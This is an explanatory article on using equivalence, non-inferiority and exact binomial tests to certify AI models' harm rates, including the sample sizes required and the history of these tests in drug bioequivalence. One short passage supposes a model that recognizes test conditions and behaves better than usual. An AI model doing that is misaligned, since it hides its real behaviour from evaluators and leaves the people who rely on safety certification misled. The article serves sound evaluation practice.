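# Equivalence tests for AI harm rates: what they can show and how many test items they need

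## Why finding no harm, or no difference, does not show safety

An equivalence test is a statistical test of the claim that a quantity lies inside a range fixed in advance as acceptable. It assumes that the quantity lies outside the range unless there is enough evidence that it lies inside. Most tests in everyday scientific use instead assume that there is no effect, or no difference between two groups, and look for evidence against that. Drug regulators adopted equivalence testing to decide whether a generic medicine behaves like the original, and the method also suits claims about how often an AI model produces harmful output.

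Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the usual safety evaluation before release. The developer assembles a set of adversarial prompts, scores the model's responses for harmfulness, and compares the result with an earlier version or with a threshold. Finding no significant difference between the new model and the old one does not show that the new model is as safe as the old one, and finding no harmful outputs does not show that it is harmless. Both results are easier to get with a small test than with a large one.

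### A chatbot and 500 prompts

Suppose evaluators test a company's new chatbot on 500 prompts drawn at random from a fixed source. They run each prompt once, and a judge (a person or another model) labels each output harmful or not. They want to estimate the harm rate, which is the probability that an output is harmful. This rate is specific to the model, the source of prompts, the sampling setting (for instance, how much randomness the model uses in picking words) and the definition of harm. A stricter definition raises the harm rate for the same model, which is why Kaur denies that a harm rate is a property of the model alone. For now, we assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the prompts are independent.

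Suppose the judge finds 10 harmful outputs out of 500, an observed rate of 2%. The true harm rate could easily be different. Even if it were exactly 2%, the count would vary between repeats of the test, and about 96% of repeats would find between 4 and 16 harmful outputs (0.8% to 3.2%).

A confidence interval expresses this scatter as a range for the true rate. The procedure for a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For 10 harmful outputs in 500, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, with up to a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. Someone concerned only that the rate is too high can put the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives a one-sided interval from zero to 3.4%. A two-sided 90% interval has the same upper limit, which is why 90% intervals are common in equivalence testing even though the tests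 run at the 5% level.

In a hypothesis test, the analyst assumes a null hypothesis until the data contradict it, and tests it against an alternative hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below the significance level, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis in favor of the alternative. Otherwise, the analyst fails to reject the null hypothesis, which is much weaker than confirming it.

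A test makes a type I error when it rejects a true null hypothesis and a type II error when it fails to reject a false one. The significance level caps the probability of a type I error. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error when a stated alternative is true. An analyst can choose a 5% significance level however many items the test has, but then needs more items to increase power. Power also depends on how far the truth lies from the null hypothesis, so a power figure means little unless the assumed true value is given.

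### From "no significant difference" to "as safe"

The company now runs its old chatbot on another 500 prompts from the same source. The old model gives 10 harmful outputs, compared with 15 for the new one. The standard two-sided test, whose null hypothesis is that the two harm rates are equal, gives a p-value of about 0.31. Because this is far from significant, the company announces that the new model is as safe as the old one.

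The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the harm rates (new minus old) runs from −0.9 to +2.9 percentage points, so the new model might be slightly safer, or it might produce harmful output more than twice as often as the old one.

Low power can produce a result like this. Suppose the true harm rates were 2% for the old model and 4% for the new one. With 500 prompts per model, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect that difference only about 46% of the time, so the company would have a better than even chance of reporting no significant difference. With 100 prompts per model, the power drops to about 11%, so treating non-significance as proof of safety rewards companies for testing as little as possible.

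Medical researchers have long mistaken a non-significant difference for evidence that treatments are equivalent. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Linde and van Ravenzwaaij (2023), in *baymedr*, say that a large proportion of biomedical studies still falsely claim equivalence based on non-significant tests.

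A larger test of no difference helps less than one might hope. Axelsson (2025) points out in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a critic can always attribute a non-significant result to poor precision, however large the study. A very large study can also give a significant result for a trivial difference, because the test does not take into account how large a difference would matter. With 500,000 prompts per model, for example, observed harm rates of 2.0% and 2.1% differ significantly, though few people would delay a release over 0.1 percentage points.

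Researchers who evaluate language models have begun to object to the same inference. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper on how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, compares three pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For two of the pairs, the confidence interval for the difference included zero, which would conventionally be read as "no difference". But an equivalence test, with a margin fixed beforehand, was inconclusive for all three pairs.

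### From "no harmful outputs" to "no harm"

Now suppose that the judge finds nothing harmful in the new model's 500 outputs. The observed rate is zero, and zero is the single value that fits the data best. Plenty of other values fit nearly as well. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true harm rate and n is the number of prompts:

| True harm rate | Chance of no harm in 50 prompts | Chance of no harm in 500 prompts |
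|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.004% |

A model that gives a harmful output on average once in every 500 prompts will still produce none in a 500-prompt test more than a third of the time. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. For 500 prompts, that limit is about 0.6%, which would mean some 6,000 harmful outputs over a million conversations that resembled the test prompts, with one output each. For 50 prompts, the limit is 5.8%, though the reported result, "no harmful outputs", would be the same.

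A clean result is good evidence that harm is not common, but almost no evidence on whether a rare harm is even rarer. Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, favors one harm rate over another. The result is about 14 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is respectable evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which should barely change anyone's opinion.

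### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

In the comparison of the two chatbots, the claim of safety was the null hypothesis, so the company only had to fail to disprove it. The remedy is to make that claim the alternative hypothesis, so that the data have to support it. This requires evaluators to set a margin, the largest difference from the old model that they will accept, before they see the results.

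Statisticians distinguish three kinds of comparison by their null hypotheses. For harm rates, where lower is better, they come out as follows.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim if the analyst rejects it | Error that the significance level limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The new model's harm rate is no lower than the old one's | The new model is safer | Announcing an improvement that does not exist |
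| Non-inferiority | The new model's harm rate is higher by at least the margin | The new model is not worse by as much as the margin | Passing a model that is worse by the margin or more |
| Equivalence | The harm rates differ by at least the margin, in either direction | The harm rates are similar | Calling two models similar when they differ by the margin or more |

The last column is the important one for safety. When a company fails to find a difference and declares its model as safe as the previous one, it may be making a type II error, which a 5% significance level does not limit. In a non-inferiority or equivalence test, passing a worse model is a type I error, so the 5% level limits it directly. Low power is still a problem, but now for the developer, who may be unable to prove a true claim of safety if the test is too small.

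The 90% interval for the difference between the two chatbots' harm rates runs from −0.6 to +2.6 points. It includes zero, so the company cannot claim superiority. With a margin of 1 point, the company cannot claim non-inferiority either, because the upper end of the interval is well above 1. With a margin of 3 points, the same 1,000 outputs would establish both non-inferiority and equivalence at the 5% level. How reassuring a "non-inferior" result is depends on the margin, and a 3-point margin would let the harm rate rise from 2% to almost 5%.

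*SafeStart* (2026) uses the same 3-point margin as the example. The paper studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks and can become less safe when an operator uses fewer of them to save computation. It uses a conventional significance test to check whether the reduced model differs from the original. For its proposed remedy, it uses a non-inferiority test instead, which requires the upper end of a 90% interval for the change in harmful responses to stay below +3 points.

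Two harm rates can also be both significantly different and equivalent. In the comparison with 500,000 prompts per model, the rates differ significantly and are equivalent within any margin much above 0.1 percentage points. These results are compatible because a significance test is used to detect any difference, while an equivalence test is used to rule out differences big enough to matter.

Evaluators can apply the same reasoning without an old model by testing one chatbot against a safe limit, the highest harm rate they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above this limit, so a type I error is a false certification, which means declaring a model within the limit when it is not.

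### How drug regulators came to test for equivalence

Pharmacologists met the problem in the early 1970s, when there were reports of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, recount that American doctors were prescribing more generic digoxin at the time, and that a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased how much of the drug patients absorbed from its tablets. Two products with the same dose of the same drug could evidently act differently in the body. The dose itself also varied in some products. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* tells of a manufacturer that mixed its digoxin by rolling a drum across the floor, and whose tablets contained between 10% and 156% of the stated amount.

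The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in 1972 with a rule later known as the power approach. A company tested the null hypothesis that the generic and the original reached the same average level in the blood. If the difference was not significant, and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference of 20%, the products counted as equivalent. The rule excluded the smallest studies, but it still inferred equivalence from a non-significant difference. Clinical trials had the same problem, and in 1982 William Blackwelder proposed reversing the hypotheses, using a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the standard therapy beats the new one by a stated amount.

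In 1984, the Hatch-Waxman Act allowed generic drugs onto the American market without a repeat of the original's preclinical and clinical testing, as *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs* explains. This made the comparison of blood levels much more important. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at FDA, showed the flaws in the power approach in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. He made non-equivalence the null hypothesis and tested it with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the acceptable range.

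One of Schuirmann's examples shows what was wrong with the old rule, the power approach. Differences of up to 20 units are acceptable, and a small study finds a difference of 10 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that difference) of 6. Under the power approach, the products count as equivalent. If a more careful study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, they no longer pass, because the more precise estimate makes the difference statistically significant. With the two one-sided tests at the 5% level, only the more careful study shows equivalence. Schuirmann also found that the power approach's worst-case probability of falsely declaring equivalence was about 6% in a study of a dozen volunteers and climbed toward 20% as studies grew. Many of its users had believed that this probability was limited to 5%.

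FDA adopted the new procedure in guidance of July 1992, which required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average blood measures to fall entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) attributes them to a clinical judgment that a product outside the range should not reach the market. The rule also relies on the assumption that similar blood levels mean similar effects on patients. Schall and Endrenyi report that a literature search in 2000 found essentially no therapeutic failures among products that had passed.

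American law still calls a generic drug bioequivalent if its rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's, as quoted in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026). A study too small to detect a difference could meet that literal wording. In practice, FDA asks for enough volunteers to give the study adequate power to demonstrate bioequivalence.

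## How an interval hypothesis works, and why a harm rate usually needs only its upper limit

Schuirmann's two one-sided tests, usually shortened to TOST, are still the standard equivalence test. Statisticians call the acceptable range the equivalence interval and label its ends a and b. The null hypothesis has two parts, one on each side of the interval, and the analyst tests them separately:

- The lower test has the null hypothesis that the true value is at or below a.
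- The upper test has the null hypothesis that the true value is at or above b.

The analyst can claim equivalence only by rejecting both, which means that the larger of the two p-values decides the outcome.

In the two-chatbot example, the new model produced 15 harmful outputs in 500, against 10 in 500 for the other model. Its observed harm rate is therefore 1 percentage point higher, with a standard error of about 0.99 points. With a margin of 3 points, the equivalence interval runs from −3 to +3. The observed difference is 4 points, or about 4 standard errors, above the lower end, and the lower test gives a p-value of 0.00003. The difference is 2 points below the upper end, and the upper test gives a p-value of 0.02. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluators can claim equivalence. With a margin of 2 points, they cannot, because the upper test gives a p-value of 0.16, even though the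 lower test still rejects easily.

### Why each test can use the full 5%

TOST doesn't need a lower significance level for each of its two tests. Analysts often make that correction because two tests usually give two chances of a false result, but a false claim of equivalence requires both TOST tests to reject. Suppose the new chatbot's harm rate is at least 3 points higher than the old one's. The null hypothesis of the upper test is then true, and that test rejects it at most 5% of the time, so both tests reject together at most 5% of the time. The same argument applies to the lower test if the new chatbot's rate is at least 3 points lower. The true difference can't be beyond both ends at once, so the two risks aren't added together.

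The statistician Roger Berger gave the general form of this argument in 1982. He called the procedure an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union of several possibilities and the claim is that none of them holds. It is easy to confuse with the union-intersection method, in which a single rejection is enough to support the claim. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) corrects this confusion, explaining that running each test at 5% in the union-intersection method pushes the overall error rate above 5%.

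Suppose a developer sets separate limits for four kinds of harm. If the developer claims only that the model is within all four limits, each test can run at the 5% significance level. If the developer instead announces whichever limits the model passes, a model whose harm rates are exactly at all four limits has up to a 19% chance of earning at least one false announcement, assuming the tests are independent. The stricter claim has less power. Under the same assumption, a model with 90% power on each test has only a 66% chance of passing all four.

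### Where the 90% interval comes from

At the 5% level, the lower test rejects exactly when the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is above a, and the upper test rejects exactly when the one-sided 95% upper limit is below b. Each limit leaves 5% beyond it, so together they form a two-sided 90% interval. Both tests therefore reject exactly when this interval lies entirely between a and b. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* to check whether medical AI models work equally well for different groups of patients.

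For differences, the 90% interval gives the same verdict as a 95% interval that Berger and Jason Hsu described in a 1996 review, so using 90% doesn't lower the standard. Their interval is the 90% interval, extended to reach zero if it doesn't already include it. Because it always includes zero, it can miss a positive true difference only by ending too low, and a negative one only by starting too high. In either case, it misses at most 5% of the time.

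Berger and Hsu also warned against treating "use a 90% interval" as a general recipe, because the rule depends on leaving 5% at each end. A 90% interval can also leave the whole 10% at the upper end. For 10 harmful outputs in 500, that interval runs from zero to about 3.1%, whereas leaving 5% at the upper end gives an upper limit of 3.4%. Anyone who uses the 3.1% limit to certify models runs a 10% risk of false certification.

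### A harm rate cannot be too low

A harm rate is a probability, so it can't be negative. If evaluators accept every rate from zero up to a safe limit p0, the null hypothesis of the lower test is that the harm rate is below zero, which is impossible. They therefore need only the upper test, whose null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least p0.

Suppose the safe limit is 4% and the judge finds 10 harmful outputs in 500. If the true rate were 4%, only about 1% of such tests would find 10 or fewer. This gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is low enough for the evaluators to certify the chatbot. With a safe limit of 3%, the p-value would be 0.11, which is too high to certify it.

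Drug regulators need a lower limit because too little of a drug in the blood can leave a patient untreated. Too little harm is not a problem in the same way, and a lower limit on it leads to absurd results. If evaluators accept harm rates between 0.5% and 4% and test 500 prompts, they need at least 6 harmful outputs to reject the lower null hypothesis at the 5% level, and at most 12 to reject the upper one. A chatbot that produces between 6 and 12 harmful outputs therefore passes, while one that produces none fails. Testing more prompts would not help the second chatbot if it still produced no harmful outputs, because that result can never show that a harm rate is above 0.5%.

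| True harm rate | Chance of passing with only the 4% upper limit | Chance of passing with a 0.5% lower limit as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.5% | Over 99.9% | 4% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 38% |
| 2% | 79% | 73% |
| 4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The lower limit gives no extra protection against a model at 4%, and it fails nearly every model that is much better than required.

When evaluators compare two models, though, the difference between their harm rates can be negative, so the lower null hypothesis could be true. Evaluators drop it when they don't mind if the new model is much safer, which turns the equivalence test into a non-inferiority test.

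### When a lower limit has work to do

Evaluators sometimes do mind if the harm rate falls. An engineer who compresses a model or speeds it up usually wants to say that it still behaves like the original. If its harm rate drops sharply, its behavior has changed, and earlier tests of the original may no longer apply. *SafeStart* found that running fewer experts made two models, Moonlight and Qwen3, safer. Its remedy aims to restore the original model's refusals, not add to them, so the paper counts a change as equivalent to zero only if the 90% interval lies between −3 and +3 points.

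*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applies the same two-sided margin to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. With strict checking and no randomness in the choice of words, the output should match what the larger model would have written alone. About 91% of 2,859 outputs matched exactly, and most of the rest differed in ways that did not affect the safety verdict. TOST supported equivalence in 25 of 27 comparisons. The other two measured ability, not safety. Each showed an observed difference of exactly zero, but both versions scored at the ceiling of the scale, where the simple formula for the interval fails. The formula also fails at the floor, where many harm rates are. If neither model produces any harmful output, it gives an interval of zero width, even though the true difference is still uncertain.

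Even a successful two-sided test shows only that two averages are close. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and task. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 combinations, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance, which an equivalence test requires.

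A two-sided margin also needs a rule for results that are neither equivalent nor clearly bad. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which studies whether steering a model's behavior reduces accuracy more after compression, uses three labels. A result is "Equivalent" if the 90% interval lies within 3 accuracy points of zero, "Meaningfully Worse" if it lies entirely above +3, and "Inconclusive" otherwise. Every result for a single model was inconclusive. That label is more informative than reporting only that the equivalence test failed, which could mean either that the compressed model was worse or that the test was too small. However, the rule would also label an interval entirely below −3 "Inconclusive", even though it would be good evidence that steering reduces accuracy less after compression.

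Evaluators might also want a lower limit to catch a model that refuses too much, but it is a poor test for this. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless and would fail because its harm rate is zero, but a chatbot that refuses only what it should would fail too. It is better to measure refusals of harmless requests directly, as *SafeStart* does with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Evaluators can then set one upper limit for harmful outputs and another for needless refusals. Because the model has to pass both tests, the intersection-union argument applies, and evaluators can run each test at the full 5% level.

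A very low harm rate can also mean that the judge is broken, because a judge that labels everything harmless gives every model a perfect score. A lower limit would flag that score, but it couldn't distinguish a broken judge from a good model. A direct check can, by giving the judge outputs already known to be harmful and counting how many it catches. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a similar check on a different kind of measurement. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and found that none did better than chance. To show that the method could have detected the ability, Ferrara trained a model to report the alterations and tested it with the same procedure. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

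The same reasoning applies to a model that recognizes when it is in a test and behaves better than usual. Its low harm rate looks like a safe model's, so evaluators would learn more by comparing its behavior on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use.

A low harm rate can still be a sign of a fault when there is something to compare it with. Suppose a model has had a harm rate of 2% for months and then produces nothing harmful in 500 prompts from the same source. If nothing has changed, the chance of that is about 0.004%, so the evaluators should look for a fault before they believe the result. This is an ordinary significance test with the old rate as its null hypothesis, and it doesn't require a lower limit in the safety claim.

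### Objections to TOST

In a small study, TOST can have no chance of showing equivalence. If the 90% interval is wider than the equivalence interval, it can't fit inside, whatever the observed difference. With 500 prompts per model and a margin of 1 point, the chatbots' interval extends about 1.6 points to each side of the observed difference, so the evaluators couldn't have claimed equivalence even if that difference had been zero. At observed harm rates of about 2%, they would need roughly 1,060 prompts per model to be able to claim equivalence, and then only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero.

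*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh, 2021) gives similar minimums for showing that two quantities are practically uncorrelated. At the 5% level, TOST cannot support that claim with fewer than 1,091 observations if the limits are ±0.05, or fewer than 279 if they are ±0.10. Watson and colleagues found the problem in a published model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. They asked whether its performance for 1,981 non-White patients was between 0.80 and 1.25 times its performance for 2,249 White patients. The test had high power to show this for the share of recurrences the model caught (about 93%), but essentially none for the share it missed (about 7%), because a difference of one percentage point is proportionally much larger for a small share.

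Some statisticians have designed more powerful tests in response. In *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) point out that TOST is biased, meaning that for some true values inside the interval, the chance of supporting the claim is below the 5% significance level. That chance falls toward zero as the data get noisier. Their alternative keeps the false-claim rate at 5% and supports equivalence whenever TOST does, and in some cases where TOST doesn't. In one of their examples, the acceptable difference is 1 unit either way and the standard error is 0.55. If the true difference is zero, the new test has almost twice the power of TOST.

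The extra power comes from claiming equivalence on very noisy data. Shieh proposes a similar test for correlations. In one worked case, the claim is that the true correlation is between 0.05 and 0.15, and there are only 25 observations. The test supports the claim if the observed correlation is between about 0.087 and 0.114, even though a 90% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.10 would run from about −0.25 to 0.42. The test has a false-claim rate of 5%, as intended. But if the true correlation is 0.10, in the middle of the range, the chance of passing is only slightly above 5%, so a pass is almost no evidence for the claim.

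Perlman and Wu (1999) attack this whole line of work in *The Emperor's New Tests*. In their parable, a young statistician admits to the emperor that the new test would declare the difference smaller than 1 even if the estimated variance were ten billion. They show that TOST is the same as the likelihood ratio test, a standard method that compares how well the two hypotheses fit the data, and they argue that TOST is right not to declare equivalence when the data are too noisy. For anyone who finds that unsatisfactory, they recommend collecting more observations rather than devising new tests.

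Brown and colleagues replied to this criticism that they had looked for a fundamental argument against such claims and not found one. They conceded that their test could embarrass its user by declaring equivalence when the estimated difference was outside the acceptable range, and they offered modified versions. With one of these, any result that passes would also pass with less noise, which was not true of the old power approach. They also say that the gain over TOST is negligible when the maximum power is above 80%. Perlman and Wu have the stronger argument for AI evaluations, where another thousand prompts usually cost much less than another thousand patients.

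Most of this dispute doesn't affect a harm rate with only an upper limit, because there is no second test to reduce the power. The test is still slightly conservative, since harmful outputs come in whole numbers. In the example with 500 prompts and a safe limit of 4%, passing models with up to 12 harmful outputs gives a false-certification risk of at most 3.6%, and allowing 13 would raise that maximum to 6.2%. To use the full 5%, the evaluators could pass a model with exactly 13 harmful outputs about 53% of the time, chosen at random, though it is hard to imagine a regulator accepting this. The software that Wellek and Ziegler wrote to accompany Stefan Wellek's textbook on equivalence testing calculates power for both randomized tests and the conservative non-randomized versions.

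Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, makes a broader objection, which does apply to harm rates. He argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so it should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be, and he finds that this approach can give seriously different results from a significance test. A 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model that could help someone build a weapon is more serious than a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a recipe chatbot. But a developer and a regulator may never agree on how bad each mistake would be, and a fixed error rate lets them agree on a test anyway.

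### Reporting the tightest limit

Evaluators can also report the tightest limit that the data would support, rather than a pass or fail against a fixed limit, which leaves more of the decision to readers. Ferrara does this for the models' ability to detect changes in their own computation, measured as the probability that a model gives a higher detection score to an altered run than to an unaltered one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance. The tightest margin around 0.5 is the distance from 0.5 to the estimate, plus 1.645 standard errors for a test at the 5% level. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the estimate was about 0.5007 and the tightest margin was below 0.15 percentage points.

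For the two chatbots, the tightest margin is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.99, or about 2.6 points. For a single harm rate, the tightest margin is the one-sided 95% upper limit, so a reader who would accept a harm rate of 4% and another who would accept only 2% can both use the same report.

No model can fail under this form of report, because every test supports some limit. A developer who learns that the data support 5.8% can announce that the model is "within a safe limit of 5.8%", as if that limit had been set before the test. Watson and colleagues want analysts to choose the margin first and derive the sample size from it. They allow analysts to describe a tighter range after seeing the data, but only in addition to the verdict on the original margin. For example, an evaluator who had fixed a safe limit of 4% before testing the first chatbot could report that it passed and add that the data support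 any limit down to about 3.4%.

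## Testing one model against a fixed limit

The simplest safety claim is that one model's harm rate is below a safe limit p0. If the items are independent draws from one source, the number of harmful outputs follows a binomial distribution, so evaluators can calculate the test's error rates exactly.

### The exact binomial test

A model with harm rate p produces exactly i harmful outputs in n items with probability C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. Adding these probabilities for i = 0 to k gives the chance of at most k harmful outputs. The evaluators choose n, then find the largest k for which this chance is at most 5% when p equals the limit p0. They certify the model if it produces at most k harmful outputs.

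With 500 items and a safe limit of 1%, a model at exactly 1% has a 0.66% chance of producing no harmful outputs, a 3.32% chance of producing exactly one, and an 8.36% chance of producing exactly two. The running totals are 0.66%, 3.98% and 12.3%, so k is 1. With only 200 items, a model at the limit would have a 13% chance of producing no harmful outputs, so even that result could not certify a model.

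The calculation uses only p0, although the null hypothesis covers every harm rate from p0 upward. A higher harm rate makes a low count less likely, so a model exactly at the limit is more likely to be falsely certified than one above it. Keeping that chance to at most 5% at the limit therefore keeps it to at most 5% for every higher harm rate.

Evaluators can also calculate an upper limit on the harm rate from the observed count. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit, based on a method C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the harm rate at which the chance of k or fewer harmful outputs would be 5%. For 500 items, the limit is 0.60% with no harmful outputs, 0.95% with one and 1.25% with two. Only the first two are below 1%, which matches the test. The two methods always agree because the chance of a low count falls as the harm rate rises. If that chance is already 5% or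 less at p0, the rate at which it equals 5% can't be higher than p0.

### Clean results and the rule of three

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in medicine in 1983.

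The rule gives a slightly higher, and so more cautious, limit than the exact calculation at every sample size: 0.577% instead of 0.574% for 520 clean items, and 30% instead of 26% for 10. Similar shortcuts work for other small counts when harm is rare: the limit is about 4.74/n with one harmful output, 6.30/n with two and 7.75/n with three.

The same equation gives the smallest test that can certify a model at all, which is one that allows no harmful outputs:

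| Safe limit | Items for a 5% false-certification risk | Items for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Kaur compared eight public test sets with these counts. Seven have at least 299 items, so a clean result on any of them would support a limit of 1%. None has the 2,995 items needed to support a limit of 0.1%. The largest has 2,100, and they are multiple-choice questions, not attempts to draw out harmful text. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 adversarial prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result 73% of the time.

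### Giving a good model a fair chance of passing

The item counts in the table limit the chance that a bad model passes, but not the chance that a good model fails. With a limit of 0.1% and 2,995 items, a model fails if it produces a single harmful output. A model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, fails 78% of the time. A model at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, still fails 26% of the time.

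These percentages are almost the same for the other two limits. In general, a test that allows no harmful outputs and has a 5% false-certification risk reaches 80% power only when the true harm rate is less than about a thirteenth of the limit.

Adding items can make a good model less likely to pass. At a limit of 0.1%, evaluators using 4,000 items still can't allow any harmful outputs, because a model at the limit would produce one or none about 9% of the time. The model at 0.01% has more chances to fail, so the test's power drops from 74% to 67%. The extra items do benefit the public by reducing the false-certification risk to 1.8%. The test becomes easier for a good model to pass only at 4,742 items, when the evaluators can allow one harmful output.

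The next table gives the fewest test items needed, at each true harm rate, to test a 0.1% limit with at least 80% power and at most a 5% risk of false certification.

| True harm rate | Items | Harmful outputs allowed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 2,995 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 4,742 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.02% | 6,294 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.05% | 19,439 | 12 | 82% |
| 0.08% | About 140,700 | 121 | 80% |

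The power exceeds 80% in most rows because the number of allowed harmful outputs must be a whole number. For other limits, the item counts scale almost exactly with 1/p0 if the ratio of the true rate to the limit is fixed. Certifying a model whose true rate is half the limit takes about 1,940 items for a 1% limit and about 194,000 for a 0.01% limit, with 12 harmful outputs allowed in both cases.

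The number of items needed rises so steeply as a model's rate nears the limit because the test has to distinguish two counts. With 19,439 items, a model at the limit produces about 19.4 harmful outputs on average, and a model at half the limit about 9.7. Each count varies between tests with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of its average, so about 4.4 and 3.1. A cutoff of 12 fits between them. With as many items, a model at 0.08% would produce 15.6 on average, and a cutoff low enough to stop a model at the limit would also stop most models at 0.08%.

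For larger counts, this reasoning gives a formula. The cutoff has to be about 1.645 standard deviations below the average count at the limit, to keep the false-certification risk at 5%, and about 0.84 standard deviations above the average count at the true rate p1, to give 80% power. The distance between the two averages is n(p0 − p1), so

n ≈ [(1.645√p0 + 0.84√p1) / (p0 − p1)]².

The number of items needed depends most on the gap between the model's true harm rate and the limit, because the formula divides by the square of that gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items. A model exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many items the test uses. If the required test is too expensive, making the model safer can cost less than buying more items.

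The developer doesn't know the true rate when planning the test, and an optimistic guess lowers the model's chance of passing. If the developer plans for 0.01% and runs 4,742 items, but the true rate is 0.05%, the model has only a 31% chance of passing. The false-certification risk is still at most 5%, because it doesn't depend on the developer's guess. A pilot run can provide a better guess, as long as the evaluators draw new items for the test itself.

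Adding items after a near miss raises the false-certification risk. Suppose evaluators run 2,995 items and find one harmful output. They then run 1,747 more and pass the model if those are clean, because one harmful output is acceptable in a test of 4,742 items. A model at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its false-certification risk is 7.6%. Evaluators who want to check the results along the way need a sequential test, which accounts for those checks in advance.

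### Why the usual interval fails near zero

The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, relies on the normal distribution. It is the observed rate, p̂, plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It works well when a test finds dozens of harmful outputs and dozens of harmless ones.

The symmetrical interval has two problems when the harm rate is near zero. First, the count of a rare event is skewed, because it can't fall below zero but can occasionally be well above its average, and a symmetrical interval doesn't reflect this skew. Second, the standard error is calculated from the same count as the estimate. If a model produces few harmful outputs by luck, both the estimate and the standard error are low, so the interval is narrow when it should allow for that luck. In the extreme case, a model that produces no harmful outputs in the test gets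 an interval of zero width.

In the test with 2,995 items and a limit of 0.1%, one harmful output gives a one-sided Wald upper confidence limit of 0.088%, while the exact one is 0.158%. Evaluators who used the Wald method would therefore pass a model with either zero or one harmful output, and their false-certification risk would be 20% instead of 5%.

The Wilson interval is a better approximation. It avoids the zero width because it calculates the standard error from the limit being tested, not from the observed rate. But it is still slightly too lenient: a model would pass at the 0.1% limit after 2,703 clean items, when the real risk of wrongly passing it is 6.7%. Since a computer can find the exact limit instantly, there is little reason to use either approximation for a rare harm.

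The planning formula in the previous part has the same weakness. For a true rate of 0.01%, it gives about 4,500 items, but a model can pass a test of that size only if it produces no harmful outputs, so the test's actual power is 64%.

### Claims that a capability is absent

The same test applies when evaluators want to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as finding a usable security flaw. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) uses the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at a rate of p0 or more. Evaluators try to reject this hypothesis with k successes in n independent trials. The paper derives exact tests and power curves for this one-sided claim, along with a sequential version.

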